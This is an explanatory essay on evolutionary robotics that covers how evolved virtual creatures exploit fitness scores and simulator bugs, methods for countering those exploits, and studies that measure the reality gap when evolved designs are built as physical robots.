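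The last repair changed which part of the movement counted. The program scored the entire distance for the first few generations, then gradually excluded more of the early movement, up to the first half. The pogo stick lay on the ground for the second half of its trial, so it lost its advantage, and Kesteloot finally got a walking machine.

Introducing the rule gradually probably helped. Few robots in a random first generation are still moving halfway through a trial, so if the score had ignored the first half of the trial from that generation on, nearly all of them would have scored zero. The gradual version first selects robots that move at all, then robots that keep moving.

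This is one amateur's account, written about seven years after the work. It doesn't give the number of runs for each version, and Kesteloot rebuilt the first two robots by hand for the web page after failing to evolve them again. The account is good evidence that changing the score can lead to a new cheat, but weaker evidence that the gradual rule produced the walker, because the bug fix and the new walls were also in place by then. Kesteloot found the bug only after noticing a robot that spun as it fell, and suspected that the program still had other bugs.

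Kesteloot also proposed, but did not try, scoring only a tenth of each trial and changing which tenth every generation. A stick that falls within one tenth of the trial would then score in about one generation in ten, and walkers would outrank it in the other nine. But when the scored tenth included the fall, any remaining sticks would have a large advantage, because they cover most of their distance in that short time.

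### Why early cheats do lasting damage

Kesteloot concluded that the real problem with simple cheats is that they make it very hard for better but initially slow machines to compete. Suppose the best 60 creatures in a population of 300 breed. A falling column scores 5 metres. A clumsy walker scores 1 metre, but its descendants could improve by 10 per cent per generation, which would take them past the column after 17 generations. Once the population contains 60 columns, the walker has no offspring, so none of that improvement happens.

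Closing the loophole later doesn't bring the walker back. The population by then consists of tall columns, which may be many mutations away from anything with legs. Taylor and Massey's one-push swimmers were stuck this way. It may therefore be better to restart from random creatures after a repair, even though this discards the generations already run.

Slow beginners lose out even when nobody cheats. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* trains a separate controller for each voxel body and describes the body's performance after C rounds of training as

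performance = A × tanh(αC / 3,000)

Here A is the highest score the body can eventually reach, α is how fast it learns, and tanh is a curve that rises and then levels off at 1. For example, a fast learner with A = 10 and α = 3 scores 7.6 after 1,000 rounds, while a slow learner with A = 20 and α = 0.9 scores 5.8. After 3,000 rounds, the fast learner scores 10.0 and the slow one 14.3. An experimenter who stops at 1,000 rounds, a common choice, keeps the fast learner even though the slow one would eventually do better. Among 250 of the best bodies in one task, learning speed had almost no correlation with eventual performance (0.05).

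Training every body for 3,000 rounds removes this bias but takes a lot of computing. A proposed remedy, AdaControl, starts each generation by training every body for 500 rounds and provisionally picking the survivors. If the survivors learn more than 10 per cent faster than the population on average, it trains every body for another 100 rounds and picks again, up to a limit of 2,000 rounds. In three tasks, AdaControl found bodies about as good as those from full training, with 65 to 81 per cent fewer rounds. In two of the tasks, the good bodies were also more varied than with full training.

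AdaControl detects a bias towards fast learners but not a bias towards cheats. A falling column needs almost no training, so it resembles an extremely fast learner, and extra training rounds would give walkers more time to catch up. If the column still scored highest after full training, AdaControl would keep it.

Mertan and Cheney found a similar problem in their exhaustive survey of small voxel bodies. The ranking of the best bodies early in training was unrelated to their final ranking, so early selection among them was close to random. When they gave an algorithm each body's estimated true fitness from the start, it consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the usual population and a tenth of the generations. The algorithm's search method was therefore adequate, but it normally had to compare bodies too early in their training.

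### Does a detailed score defeat the purpose?

Taylor and Massey objected that detailed scores defeat the aim of giving evolution only a high-level task. Kesteloot's experience supports this objection. Kesteloot later described the repeated changes to the score as micromanaging the goals, and said they only led to other kinds of cheating.

One approach is to keep the score simple and check the simulation in detail. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* follows a distinction by the roboticists Nolfi and Floreano between explicit scores, which reward particular aspects of behaviour, and implicit ones, which measure only the outcome. Explicit scores guide the search but can impose the designer's own solution. The experiment studied how communication emerges, so a bonus for signalling or for approaching a partner would have made the signal part of the goal. The score therefore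 counted only the time the robots spent over the food, and the researchers checked each part of the simulated robot in detail beforehand. An outcome-only score works if the outcome is hard to reach by cheating, but a creature scored on distance travelled can cover distance by falling.

The objection also applies more strongly to some conditions than others. Lessin and Risi's rule that every muscle must keep changing length partly dictates how the creature moves, and it would exclude a good walker that holds one muscle still. Ignoring early movement only makes explicit what the experimenter already wanted, which is for the creature to keep going, and it doesn't favour legs over fins or wriggling. Conditions like this are fairly compatible with Taylor and Massey's goal.

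A more radical view is that adding conditions treats the wrong problem. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a score meant to measure progress can itself steer the search away from the goal. They propose *novelty search*, which rewards individuals for differing from those already found.

### Competing only with similar bodies

Rewarding creatures only for having unusual bodies doesn't produce walkers. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) combined novelty with a limited form of competition, using Krcah's version of Sims's system. They described each body by its height, mass and number of active joints. A creature's novelty was its average difference from the 15 most similar bodies, and its *local competition* score was how many of those 15 it travelled farther than. The program treated these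 as separate goals, so a creature could survive by doing well on either.

A falling column compared with 15 other columns of about the same height might beat seven of them and score 7, however far it falls. A slow crawler that beats all 15 of the small bodies most like it scores 15. The columns can no longer drive out the crawlers, but the best column can still keep its place among tall bodies until a tall walker beats it.

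Lehman and Stanley compared four versions, each with 1,000 creatures, 500 generations and 15 runs:

| Version | Distance of the best creature | Variety of bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | middle | lowest |
| Novelty alone | lowest | highest |
| Novelty and competition with everyone | highest | middle |
| Novelty and local competition | middle | highest |

All four versions also rewarded variety in the genotypes. Novelty alone typically produced varied bodies that couldn't travel effectively. With local competition, a typical run maintained wormlike, one-legged and four-legged creatures at the same time, whereas runs in which all creatures competed with each other generally converged on one body plan. An earlier system by Krcah protected new genotypes by sorting creatures into species, but in preliminary experiments this usually didn't stop a run from converging.

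Lehman and Stanley measured variety and distance but didn't count exploits. Their method should limit the damage an exploit does, but it doesn't make the exploit less rewarding within its own group. They also point out that one physics engine may favour four-legged walking and another wormlike crawling, so the overall winner may reflect the simulator's design. Keeping several kinds of creature at least gives the experimenter an alternative if the fastest one turns out to rely on an exploit.

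Novelty search can improve performance as well as variety. In *Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots*, it found significantly better soft robots than a search for high fitness did. That experiment still used the settling period and the growth limits. Leaving them out would be risky because, depending on how the program measures novelty, a body that a physics error throws into an unusual position could count as new. Lehman and Stanley proposed a minimal criterion, described in *NOVELEAT*, that gives no novelty score to individuals that fail basic requirements. An energy check could be one of those requirements.

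### Separate groups and protection for newcomers

An *island model* divides the population into groups that exchange members only occasionally, so a cheat that takes over one group may not reach the others for some time. Taylor and Massey ran a few initial experiments with this kind of incomplete mixing, but not enough to tell whether it worked.

Mertan and Cheney's three algorithms offer a better test of related ideas, though in a world without any reported cheats. All three protect some robots from direct competition:

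- *MAP-Elites* keeps the best robot for each combination of active and passive cell counts, 28 places in all. It found a near-optimal body in 22 of 100 runs.
- *Age-fitness Pareto optimisation* lets one robot eliminate another only if it is fitter and has had less time to evolve. It also adds a random robot every generation. It succeeded in 17 runs.
- *Morphological innovation protection* reduces the pressure on robots with newly mutated bodies. It succeeded in 13 runs, although one of them produced the best robot of all.

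The champions from the first two methods were statistically indistinguishable, so keeping a place for every type of body didn't improve the end result. It did help with fine-tuning. In 62 runs, the MAP-Elites champion had a body that no single mutation could improve, compared with 22 for age-fitness optimisation.

The age rule looks especially useful against cheats, because a long-established family of falling columns couldn't eliminate a new walker, however far the columns fell, although a column that had only just appeared still could.

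### Staged tasks

Another approach is to teach a creature in steps, as Lessin and Risi did when they trained muscles before scoring speed. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (Lessin, Fussell and colleagues, 2015) describes a creature that learned ten skills in sequence. It first evolved to move forward, then to turn left, turn right, turn towards a light and move to it. It went on to learn to strike the ground, attack, turn away, retreat and, finally, choose between attack and retreat. After each stage, the program locked the finished part of the controller so that later skills could switch it on and off but not alter it.

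By their count this roughly doubled the number of behaviours that any earlier evolved creature had shown. It didn't remove loopholes, because every stage has a score of its own. In the final stage the creature met either a harmless target, which it should attack, or a dangerous one, which it should flee. Some creatures instead evolved one fixed reaction for each position of the light and ignored the type of target. Lessin and colleagues countered this with the score

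(f⁺ + 2n × f⁻) / (2n + 1)

where n is the number of light positions, f⁺ is the average of the better result at each position, and f⁻ is the average of the worse one. Suppose there are four positions. A creature that always attacks might score 1 with harmless targets and 0 with dangerous ones, while another scores 0.4 with both. A plain average gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the fixed reaction wins. The formula gives them 0.11 and 0.4.

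Two other stages needed a penalty for first turning the wrong way, and one of them tested the creature from 13 directions. Staging made the task easier to learn, but someone had to write and check many more scores, which strengthens Taylor and Massey's objection.

The simpler version of the method also froze the skeleton after the first skill. A body that evolved to move forward may have a joint that makes turning right impossible, and later stages can't fix it. A second version lets the body keep changing, but retests the old skills and gives zero fitness to creatures that have lost them. With a frozen skeleton, one snakelike creature's best score in ten runs for reaching upwards was 0.174. When its body could change, it grew an extra segment and scored 0.267. The second version requires more testing for every new skill.

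### Human choice

A person can reject a creature that is just a falling tower without writing a formula to detect it. Taylor and Massey relied partly on such judgement, and Thomas Ray relied on it entirely. It works well against cheats that look absurd, but poorly when the cheating looks normal. It also depends on the person's taste. Ray, for example, deliberately kept some creatures that came apart.

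Unlike computers, people also tire. In *Avoiding Local Optima with User Demonstrations*, Celis, Hornby and Bongard let the user show the system a solution instead of choosing among those it has found. A demonstration can introduce something the search would never have produced, such as a first step in a population of creatures that only fall over. Demonstrating a solution takes more effort than picking a favourite, so the system stores each demonstration and reuses it.

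People can instead contribute before the run begins. *EvoRobogami* (2022) replaced part of the random first population with human-designed robots. A balance of random and human designs worked best, and the human designs helped most when the problem was intuitive. For a behaviour that develops slowly, such as walking, they could provide the early advantage that cheating otherwise has. But if the score still favours falling, evolution can discard the human designs as it discards clumsy walkers.

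### Contests between creatures

Kesteloot hoped that a contest between predators and prey would remove the need to write a score. Turk built a world much like this in *Sticky Feet*, with up to 100 spring creatures crawling around a flat surface. Each has one point that serves as its mouth and another as its heart. When one creature's mouth comes close enough to another's heart, the program copies the winner to a random place and removes the loser. One copy in ten has mutations.

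Turk ran this world 100 times and matched the most common creature from late in each run against the most common one from earlier in the same run. The later creature made more captures in 87 contests, fewer in 11 and the same number in two. Selection had clearly improved something, and many winners had sensible bodies, with a mouth that swung from side to side in front and a heart that trailed behind. But captures decided both who reproduced and who won the comparison, so a creature that exploited the capture rule or the physics would have looked like progress too, and Turk doesn't report checking for such exploits.

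Creatures can also exploit a contest's rule for winning, as Sims found when tall ones toppled onto the cube. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses a similar contest between voxel bodies, in which a robot's score is the share of 200 time steps it spends closer to the centre than its opponent. The two scores always add up to 1, so if neither robot moves, the one standing slightly nearer the centre gets a perfect score. Testing each winner alone would show whether it can move at all.

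## How evolved designs perform when they are built

A champion can pass every test in simulation and still fail as a physical machine. Researchers measure the failure by giving the built robot the same task and comparing scores:

reality gap = simulated score − real score

The simulated and real scores must come from the same design, controller and fitness measure. If a robot crawls 2 metres in simulation and 1.5 metres on a real floor, the gap is half a metre, or 25 per cent of the simulated score.

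Some researchers use "reality gap" to mean the cause of the performance loss, not the loss itself. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, applies the term to the discrepancies between simulated and real environments, which arise because every simulation is simplified. These discrepancies don't always cause a loss. Leaving out air resistance barely affects a slow crawler, but it would raise a light jumper's simulated score.

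### Five sources of the gap

Several kinds of error can separate the two scores:

- *Simulator bugs.* The program doesn't compute what its developers intended. One example is the faulty distance calculation in PhysX that threw cans out of baskets.
- *Simplified physics.* The program works as intended, but its equations leave something out. In the common Coulomb model of friction, for instance, grip depends on how hard a foot presses but not on how much of it touches the floor. Time-step errors also belong here, because developers know about them and accept them.
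- *Wrong parameters.* The equation is adequate but a number in it is wrong, such as the floor's coefficient of friction.
- *Unmodelled motors and sensors.* Real motors weaken as they speed up, commands arrive late, and a controller may depend on information that the real robot can't sense.
- *Manufacturing error.* The built body differs from the design, perhaps because a joint is loose or a wall is too thin.

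A few tests help to separate these sources of error. If halving the time step changes the simulated score, the simulator's arithmetic is suspect. If one friction value brings simulation and reality into agreement for every design, the original value was probably wrong. If no value does, the friction model may be inadequate. Building several copies of one design and comparing their performance shows how much manufacturing error matters.

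A gait that doesn't exploit the simulator can still fail on a real robot. Suppose a 2-kilogram robot walks by pushing backwards on the floor with up to 12 newtons. It weighs 19.6 newtons, so its feet grip only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.61. It walks well in a simulator with a coefficient of 0.8, but on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.5, its feet slip at 9.8 newtons. Checking the simulation's energy balance, shortening its time step, or testing the gait in a second physics engine with the same coefficient would not reveal the problem.

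A late command can do similar damage. Suppose a body wobbles five times a second, and the controller steadies it by pushing against the wobble. If the push arrives a tenth of a second late, the body will be swinging the other way, and the push will make the wobble larger.

### How selection enlarges the gap

Suppose five robots would each travel 100 centimetres in reality, and a simulator predicts 90, 96, 101, 103 and 110. The simulator's errors average zero, but the experimenter builds the robot with the highest prediction, and it travels 10 centimetres less than predicted.

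The shortfall grows with the number of candidates. If every robot really travels 1 metre, and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the winner's score is on average:

| Candidates | Winner's simulated distance | Winner's real distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.31 m | 1.00 m |
| 100 | 1.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1,000 | 1.65 m | 1.00 m |
| 10,000 | 1.77 m | 1.00 m |

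Real designs differ in ability, so selection does find better ones. Suppose the robots' real distances also vary around 1 metre, with the same standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The highest-scoring design of 1,000 then travels 1.92 metres in simulation and 1.46 metres in reality. If the simulator's errors are twice as large, the winner's simulated distance rises to 2.45 metres, but its real distance falls to 1.29 metres.

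Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives the same bias for robot controllers trained in simulation and shows that training systematically overestimates their performance in the target environment.

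Selection favors designs that the simulator overrates. Evolution can make this bias worse than a single choice among random candidates would, because offspring inherit their parent's overestimate and later mutations can enlarge it. Repeating the trial in the same simulator doesn't help, because the error repeats too. Error makes up nearly the whole score in an extreme exploit, but a design can also accumulate many small overestimates that nobody would call exploits. The highest-scoring design is therefore likely to fall further short of its simulated performance when built than an average design from the same simulator.

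### The printed robots of 2000

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved robots made of plastic bars with ball joints. Some bars contained motors that changed their length, and a neural network without sensors controlled the motors. Each run started with 200 empty machines, which had no bars or neurons, and lasted 300 to 600 generations. Fitness was the net distance the centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of the network.

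Their simulator allowed only *quasi-static* motion, in which the robot is stable at every moment. It changed the motors' lengths by at most a centimetre at a time, then adjusted the positions of the joints to minimise a total energy, which counted bent or stretched bars, height above the floor and overlap between bodies. Nothing in this simulation has momentum, so a twitching limb can't build up speed, and a foot that sinks into the floor can't be flung back out.

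The restriction ruled out jumping and every other gait that depends on momentum. Lipson and Pollack accepted this because slow movement is easier to reproduce in reality and still allows crawling and walking.

They chose three of the winners and made each body in a 3D printer, which took between 12 and 22 hours, then snapped in the motors. The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so Lipson and Pollack also gave distances corrected for size:

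| Robot | Simulated | Real, corrected for size | Real, uncorrected | Corrected distance as share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 35 cm | 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 18 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 15 cm | 27% |

Lipson and Pollack counted all three robots as faithful copies because each moved by the same mechanism as in simulation, but only one came close to its predicted distance. The researchers attributed the shortfall in the other two to slipping limbs, which meant that the simulated friction was unrealistic. Removing momentum from the simulator did not correct this error, because even a slow robot needs friction to crawl.

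The robot with the highest simulated score lost the most performance when built, and the one with the lowest score travelled furthest in reality. Selecting designs that the simulator overestimated would produce this pattern, but three robots are far too few to establish that this is the cause.

### Silicone robots that went the wrong way

*Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* describes a larger test by a team that included the roboticist Sam Kriegman. Each robot was a 2 × 2 × 2 grid of voxels, and each voxel could be empty, passive or inflatable. That allows only 6,561 arrangements, so the team simulated them all in Voxelyze instead of evolving them. Each simulated body settled for a quarter of a second before its inflatable voxels became active.

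The team then built 108 of the designs from hollow silicone cubes 1.5 centimetres wide. None of the 24 earlier transfer studies the team listed had built more than 16 bodies, and 15 had built only one.

Building the robots also introduced errors. Uneven silicone caused leaks, which the team found by inflating the parts under water and looking for bubbles. Silicone cubes also buckle when air leaves them, which is hard to simulate, so the team let the muscles expand beyond their resting size but not shrink below it. An earlier robot with cubes twice as wide had changed shape as predicted but couldn't crawl, partly because it was too heavy.

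Of the 108 robots, the team tested the movement of nine, three times each. The two that travelled furthest in simulation also travelled furthest in reality. The same pair would lead by chance only once in 36 times, so the simulator had captured something real about these bodies. But both robots moved in the opposite direction from their simulated versions. One had a single inflatable limb, which pushed the body in simulation but pulled it in reality. The fitness measure counted distance in any direction, so it didn't register the reversal.

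The distances are also hard to compare, because the team gave each real robot 90 inflation cycles but simulated only 23.

The team tried many friction settings, but none made all nine simulated robots move in the right direction. Dividing each cube into 27 smaller ones didn't help either. A wrong friction value is therefore an unlikely explanation, which suggests that the Coulomb model itself is at fault. Other researchers had found that a soft robot anchors itself by a small contact point on a slippery surface but by its broad side on a grippy one, which reverses its direction. The Coulomb model can't reproduce that difference because it ignores contact area. The team thought this was the likely cause but hadn't yet tested a better friction model.

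Soft robots can transfer more successfully. In *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (2022), researchers optimised body and gait together, and the built robots outperformed an expert's design without retraining, but simulation errors made some designs transfer less well.

### Living machines from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) built evolved voxel designs out of living tissue. They used skin cells from frog embryos for the passive parts and heart muscle for the contracting parts. The organisms were less than a millimetre long and moved along the bottom of a dish of water.

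The first evolved designs failed to transfer to real organisms, even though they didn't obviously exploit the simulation. They evolved on simulated dry land with precisely timed muscles, and they bounded along completely off the ground for 47 per cent of the gait cycle. The real organisms were too weak to do this and never left the bottom of the dish. Kriegman and colleagues therefore put the simulated creatures in water, with weaker gravity and drag, and gave each muscle cell random timing. The new designs touched the ground 93 per cent of the time.

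The team ran evolution 100 times and passed the champions through two filters before building anything:

1. The *robustness filter* scrambled the timing of the muscle cells and ranked the designs by how well they still moved on average.
2. The *build filter* rejected designs with gaps narrower than 100 micrometres, because living tissue closes small gaps as it heals. It also rejected designs with more than half muscle, to leave room for other kinds of cells and because muscle uses up the organism's energy faster.

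Kriegman and colleagues chose a robust, stable and energy-efficient design for testing. They built six copies and recorded 27 runs of ten minutes each. They defined success as moving in the predicted direction and didn't require the organisms to match the simulated speed. The directions matched more closely than chance would explain (p < 0.01).

They also turned the design upside down. The inverted organisms travelled significantly less far, and so did the inverted simulation. Turning the organisms over should have made little difference if they had been moving by luck or unplanned twitching. The team had also suppressed the tiny beating hairs that frog skin normally grows, so only the muscle could move the body. These controls are more convincing evidence than a film of a moving organism, but they apply to one design for one task.

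### Robots built in 2025 and 2026

*Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* lists poor transfer to physical machines among the problems that have held back automatic robot design for 30 years. Recent machines have done much better, at least on simple tasks.

Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built walkers from identical modules. Each module is a ball with two rods and its own motor, battery and computer. Up to five modules can join in hundreds of billions of ways. The team searched these bodies with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next design to test, and trained a controller for each body it tested. A journal published the work in March 2026, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026).

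Yu and colleagues built three of the designs that the search found, and all three walked. The robots had trained only on flat simulated ground but crossed grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without retraining. To account for two common causes of failure, the simulation limited each motor's force to what the real motor could produce at its current speed, and it randomly replaced half of the commands with the previous ones to imitate Wi-Fi delays.

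Success here meant moving forward on every type of terrain. Yu and colleagues also compared speeds on a flat surface, where the three designs finished in the same order as in simulation. Three designs can finish in only six orders, so the match could easily be luck. A single module could roll over concrete and brick but not over grass, and the three-module robot sometimes flipped over on leaf litter and had to right itself.

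In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved object-handling machines with up to five fingers or limbs, in almost any shape. The program rejected bodies that couldn't hold their motors. During evolution the controllers could use the object's exact position, which the real robots couldn't sense. Before building a design, the team therefore trained a second controller to imitate the first using only joint positions and past commands.

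They built five designs. Four have results that can be set side by side, though the conditions differed:

| Design | In simulation | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered rotator | turned objects 35 times a minute | 13 times a minute, on 15 new objects |
| Picker | picked up and held objects 99% of the time | succeeded in 80% of attempts, on 24 new objects |
| Hanger | hung on for 20 seconds in 99.9% of episodes, from a twisting bar | hung from a stationary bar with the same 500-gram load |
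| Retriever | pulled a cube from a pipe in every episode | pulled a cube from a real pipe |

The rotator kept only 38 per cent of its simulated speed in reality. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar test objects rather than the reality gap, since the robot had trained on a different set. It still turned all 15 objects, nearly twice as fast as the best hand from an earlier study, which managed 32 turns a minute in simulation and 7 in reality. A robot can therefore work well even if it is much slower than in simulation. The picker lifted every object at least once except the heaviest, a 687-gram salt container. Its real test was easier than the simulated one in one respect, because in simulation a force kept pulling on the object.

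The fifth design, a rotator with four fingers, turned five cubes and an orange but none of the other nine objects. Whether it transferred therefore depends on whether success means turning a cube or turning any object placed in its palm. Guo and colleagues report three more designs only in simulation: one that flips a cube, one that holds a hammer, and one that does several tasks.

### Which designs get built

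These results don't show what share of all evolved champions would work in reality, because researchers choose which designs to build. Lipson and Pollack picked three robots from the winners of their runs, and Kriegman and colleagues tested one design out of 100 champions, after filtering. Filtering raises the success rate by removing designs that were likely to fail. Estimating the general rate would require building a random sample of champions, including unpromising ones.

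The recent studies are also not fully independent, because Sam Kriegman co-authored the work on the silicone robots, the frog-cell organisms, the modular walkers and the object-handling machines. The methods improved from one project to the next, so one group's accumulated experience may have contributed as much to the progress as better simulators did.

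## Methods for crossing the reality gap

To get an evolved design to work on a real machine, researchers can make the design tolerate the simulator's errors, locate those errors, correct them, or run the evolution on the machine itself. Most tests of these methods used a robot with a fixed body and evolved only its controller. Using one body makes the results easier to interpret, but some of the methods take much more work when every creature has a different body.

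### How much noise to add

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much random noise a simulation should contain. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and noted how widely the values scattered.

They then evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or to find a lamp, with no noise, with noise of the measured size, or with noise twice that size. Each combination had five runs, which makes 30 in all. Finally they gave each evolved network two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot matched the simulated one. The average marks were:

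| Simulated noise | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Finding the lamp: quality | Finding the lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount did best in every column, but the researchers scored their own robots by eye and had only five runs per combination.

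Two failures explain the result better than the averages do. One network, evolved without noise, circled the simulated room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, but the real robot's turns varied slightly. If each turn is off by about 2 degrees at random, the heading will typically be off by 10 degrees after 25 turns. The network also did not respond to anything on one side of the robot, so the robot ran into things.

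The other network evolved with double noise and used two sensors to find the lamp, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot pointed straight at the lamp, both signals were too weak to turn the wheels. In simulation, the extra noise sometimes raised both signals at once, which drove the robot forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the wall. This network scored 7 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it.

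Adding extra noise to be safe can therefore create a new exploit. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* cites this experiment and an earlier one as evidence that a simulation should match real conditions closely.

Adding realistic noise to a simulation removes exploits that need exact repetition, but it does little against a fluttering fin that gains energy at every time step, because the fin doesn't need to move exactly the same way each time.

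### Making the wrong features unreliable

The lamp-finding network could rely on the extra noise because it was there in every trial. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) therefore proposed changing the simulation between trials. The researcher first lists the few interactions that the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to commands. The program models these roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in the model. It varies everything else so much that a controller relying on it can't score well in every trial. Jakobi called the result a *minimal simulation*.

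In the first test, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The program approximated the junction with two plain corridors. It moved the robot along the first, then rotated it by 90 degrees and put it down in the middle of the second. The robot now had a wall in front of it and open space to the left and right, as at a real junction, but it also had a wall behind it, where the real maze has an opening.

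Jakobi dealt with this error by making the sensor readings from that part of the wall useless. They were as high as possible in some trials, low in others, and random in others. The corridor's width, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section also changed from trial to trial.

The simulation was about 300 lines of code. Fitness was an average over ten trials, and a run of about 1,000 generations simulated more than 17 months of driving in four hours. Jakobi then put one typical network on the real robot, which turned the right way in all 60 trials. A third of those trials were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, although no simulated corridor had been narrower than 13 centimetres. This is strong evidence that the network worked despite the simulator's errors, but the robot was slow and simple, and its important interactions were easy to list.

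Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998) extended the idea to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. Leg collisions and the belly dragging along the ground are hard to simulate, so Jakobi modelled only good walking. The program multiplied each leg's horizontal movement by a factor between 0 and 1 that decreased as the leg rose, then added up the results for each side.

Suppose two low legs on one side each push the body forward by 0.1 units, with a factor of 0.8, while two raised legs swing the other way by the same amount, with a factor of 0.2. The side then moves forward by

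2 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air doesn't push the robot at all. But the formula gives the highest speed when the robot presses down the legs that are pushing and lifts the ones that are returning, which a real walker also has to do. The errors in Jakobi's simulator in effect rewarded the intended behaviour. Penalties for losing balance and dragging the belly ruled out most other ways of scoring.

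Controllers evolved in about 14 hours. Jakobi reports that they made the real robot walk, turn away from objects and back off after a collision. However, the robot had no sensors to record its leg movements, so there are no measurements of them to compare with the simulation.

Boeing objects that an engineer has to choose the important features and build a new simulator for each behaviour. The problem is worse when bodies evolve, because the formula for the eight-legged robot assumes eight legs of known length. Too much variation can also prevent any good controller from evolving.

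Variation between trials is the useful part for creature experiments. Suppose the program picks a new contact stiffness for each of ten trials. A creature that exploits one particular stiffness bounces 8 metres in one trial and half a metre in each of the other nine. Its average is 1.25 metres, so it ranks below a walker that covers 2 metres every time. An exploit that works at any stiffness still survives, much as Kesteloot's pogo stick survived changes in gravity.

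### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Jakobi's method requires the experimenter to know in advance which parts of the simulation to distrust. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, use a few trials on the real robot to find out. Their *transferability function* takes a description of a controller and gives a score for how well the simulation matches reality for it. The function is unknown at the start, so the program learns an approximation while it evolves controllers:

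1. The program evolves controllers in simulation, and the researchers try one of them on the robot.
2. They measure the disagreement between the two, for example as the difference in distance travelled.
3. The program fits a model that predicts the disagreement for untested controllers from their similarity to tested ones.
4. Evolution continues with two main goals, high simulated fitness and low predicted disagreement.
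5. From time to time, the researchers test a controller unlike the earlier ones, and the program updates the model.
6. At the end, they choose the fittest controller whose predicted disagreement is acceptably low.

A simple weighted average illustrates the prediction. Suppose one tested gait fell 100 centimetres short of its simulated distance and another fell 10 centimetres short. If a new gait is three times as similar to the first as to the second, the first counts three times as much, and the predicted shortfall is (3 × 100 + 10) / 4 = 77.5 centimetres.

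The program keeps a gait if no other gait both travels further in simulation and has a smaller predicted shortfall on the real floor. If gait A travels 200 centimetres in simulation with a predicted shortfall of 120, and gait B travels 150 with a shortfall of 20, the program keeps both. It drops a third gait that travels 140 with a shortfall of 40, because B is better on both measures. A travels furthest in simulation, but B should travel further on the real floor, by 130 centimetres to 80.

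Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged walker with eight motors. In each case, about ten experiments on the real robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well. They argue that performance in simulation and transfer to reality often conflict, because the controllers that perform best in simulation tend to exploit effects that the simulator models badly.

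Later projects also used the same predictor. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combined it with a search for many different behaviours, and in one run evolved several hundred gaits that took a six-legged robot in different directions. In *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues used it alongside other goals to optimize the walk of DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot.

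The approach works against simulator exploits even if nobody understands them. Once a creature that flies in simulation has failed to fly in reality, the model predicts a large disagreement between simulation and reality for similar creatures too. But the description has to capture what these creatures have in common. If it records only the path of the body, a creature that glides by clenching its muscles may have much the same description as a good crawler, and the model may predict a large disagreement for both.

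A fitness loophole can easily pass a test of transferability. A tall tower falls over in reality just as it does in simulation, so the predicted disagreement between the two is close to zero. Adding transferability as a goal can even favor the tower over a creature that actually walks, because walking depends on friction and motor timing that the simulator gets slightly wrong.

Each real trial takes longer when bodies evolve, because each new body must be built. Lipson and Pollack needed 12 to 22 hours to print one body, so ten trials would take five to nine days of printing. That is feasible, but the model would then have only ten quite different bodies from which to predict how well a new one will transfer.

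### Correcting the robot's model of its own body

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson used real trials to correct the simulation instead. Their robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its program didn't know how the parts fitted together, and worked this out in 16 cycles:

1. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program evolves 15 models of the body that could explain all the readings so far.
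3. It looks for the movement on which the 15 models disagree most, and the robot makes that movement next.

If seven models predict that a movement will cause a tilt of 20 degrees to the left and eight predict 10 degrees to the right, trying that movement can rule out about half of the models. A movement for which they all predict 5 degrees would give the program very little information.

The program then used its best model to evolve a walking gait in simulation. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the program restarted the cycle, found that the leg had become shorter, and evolved a different gait.

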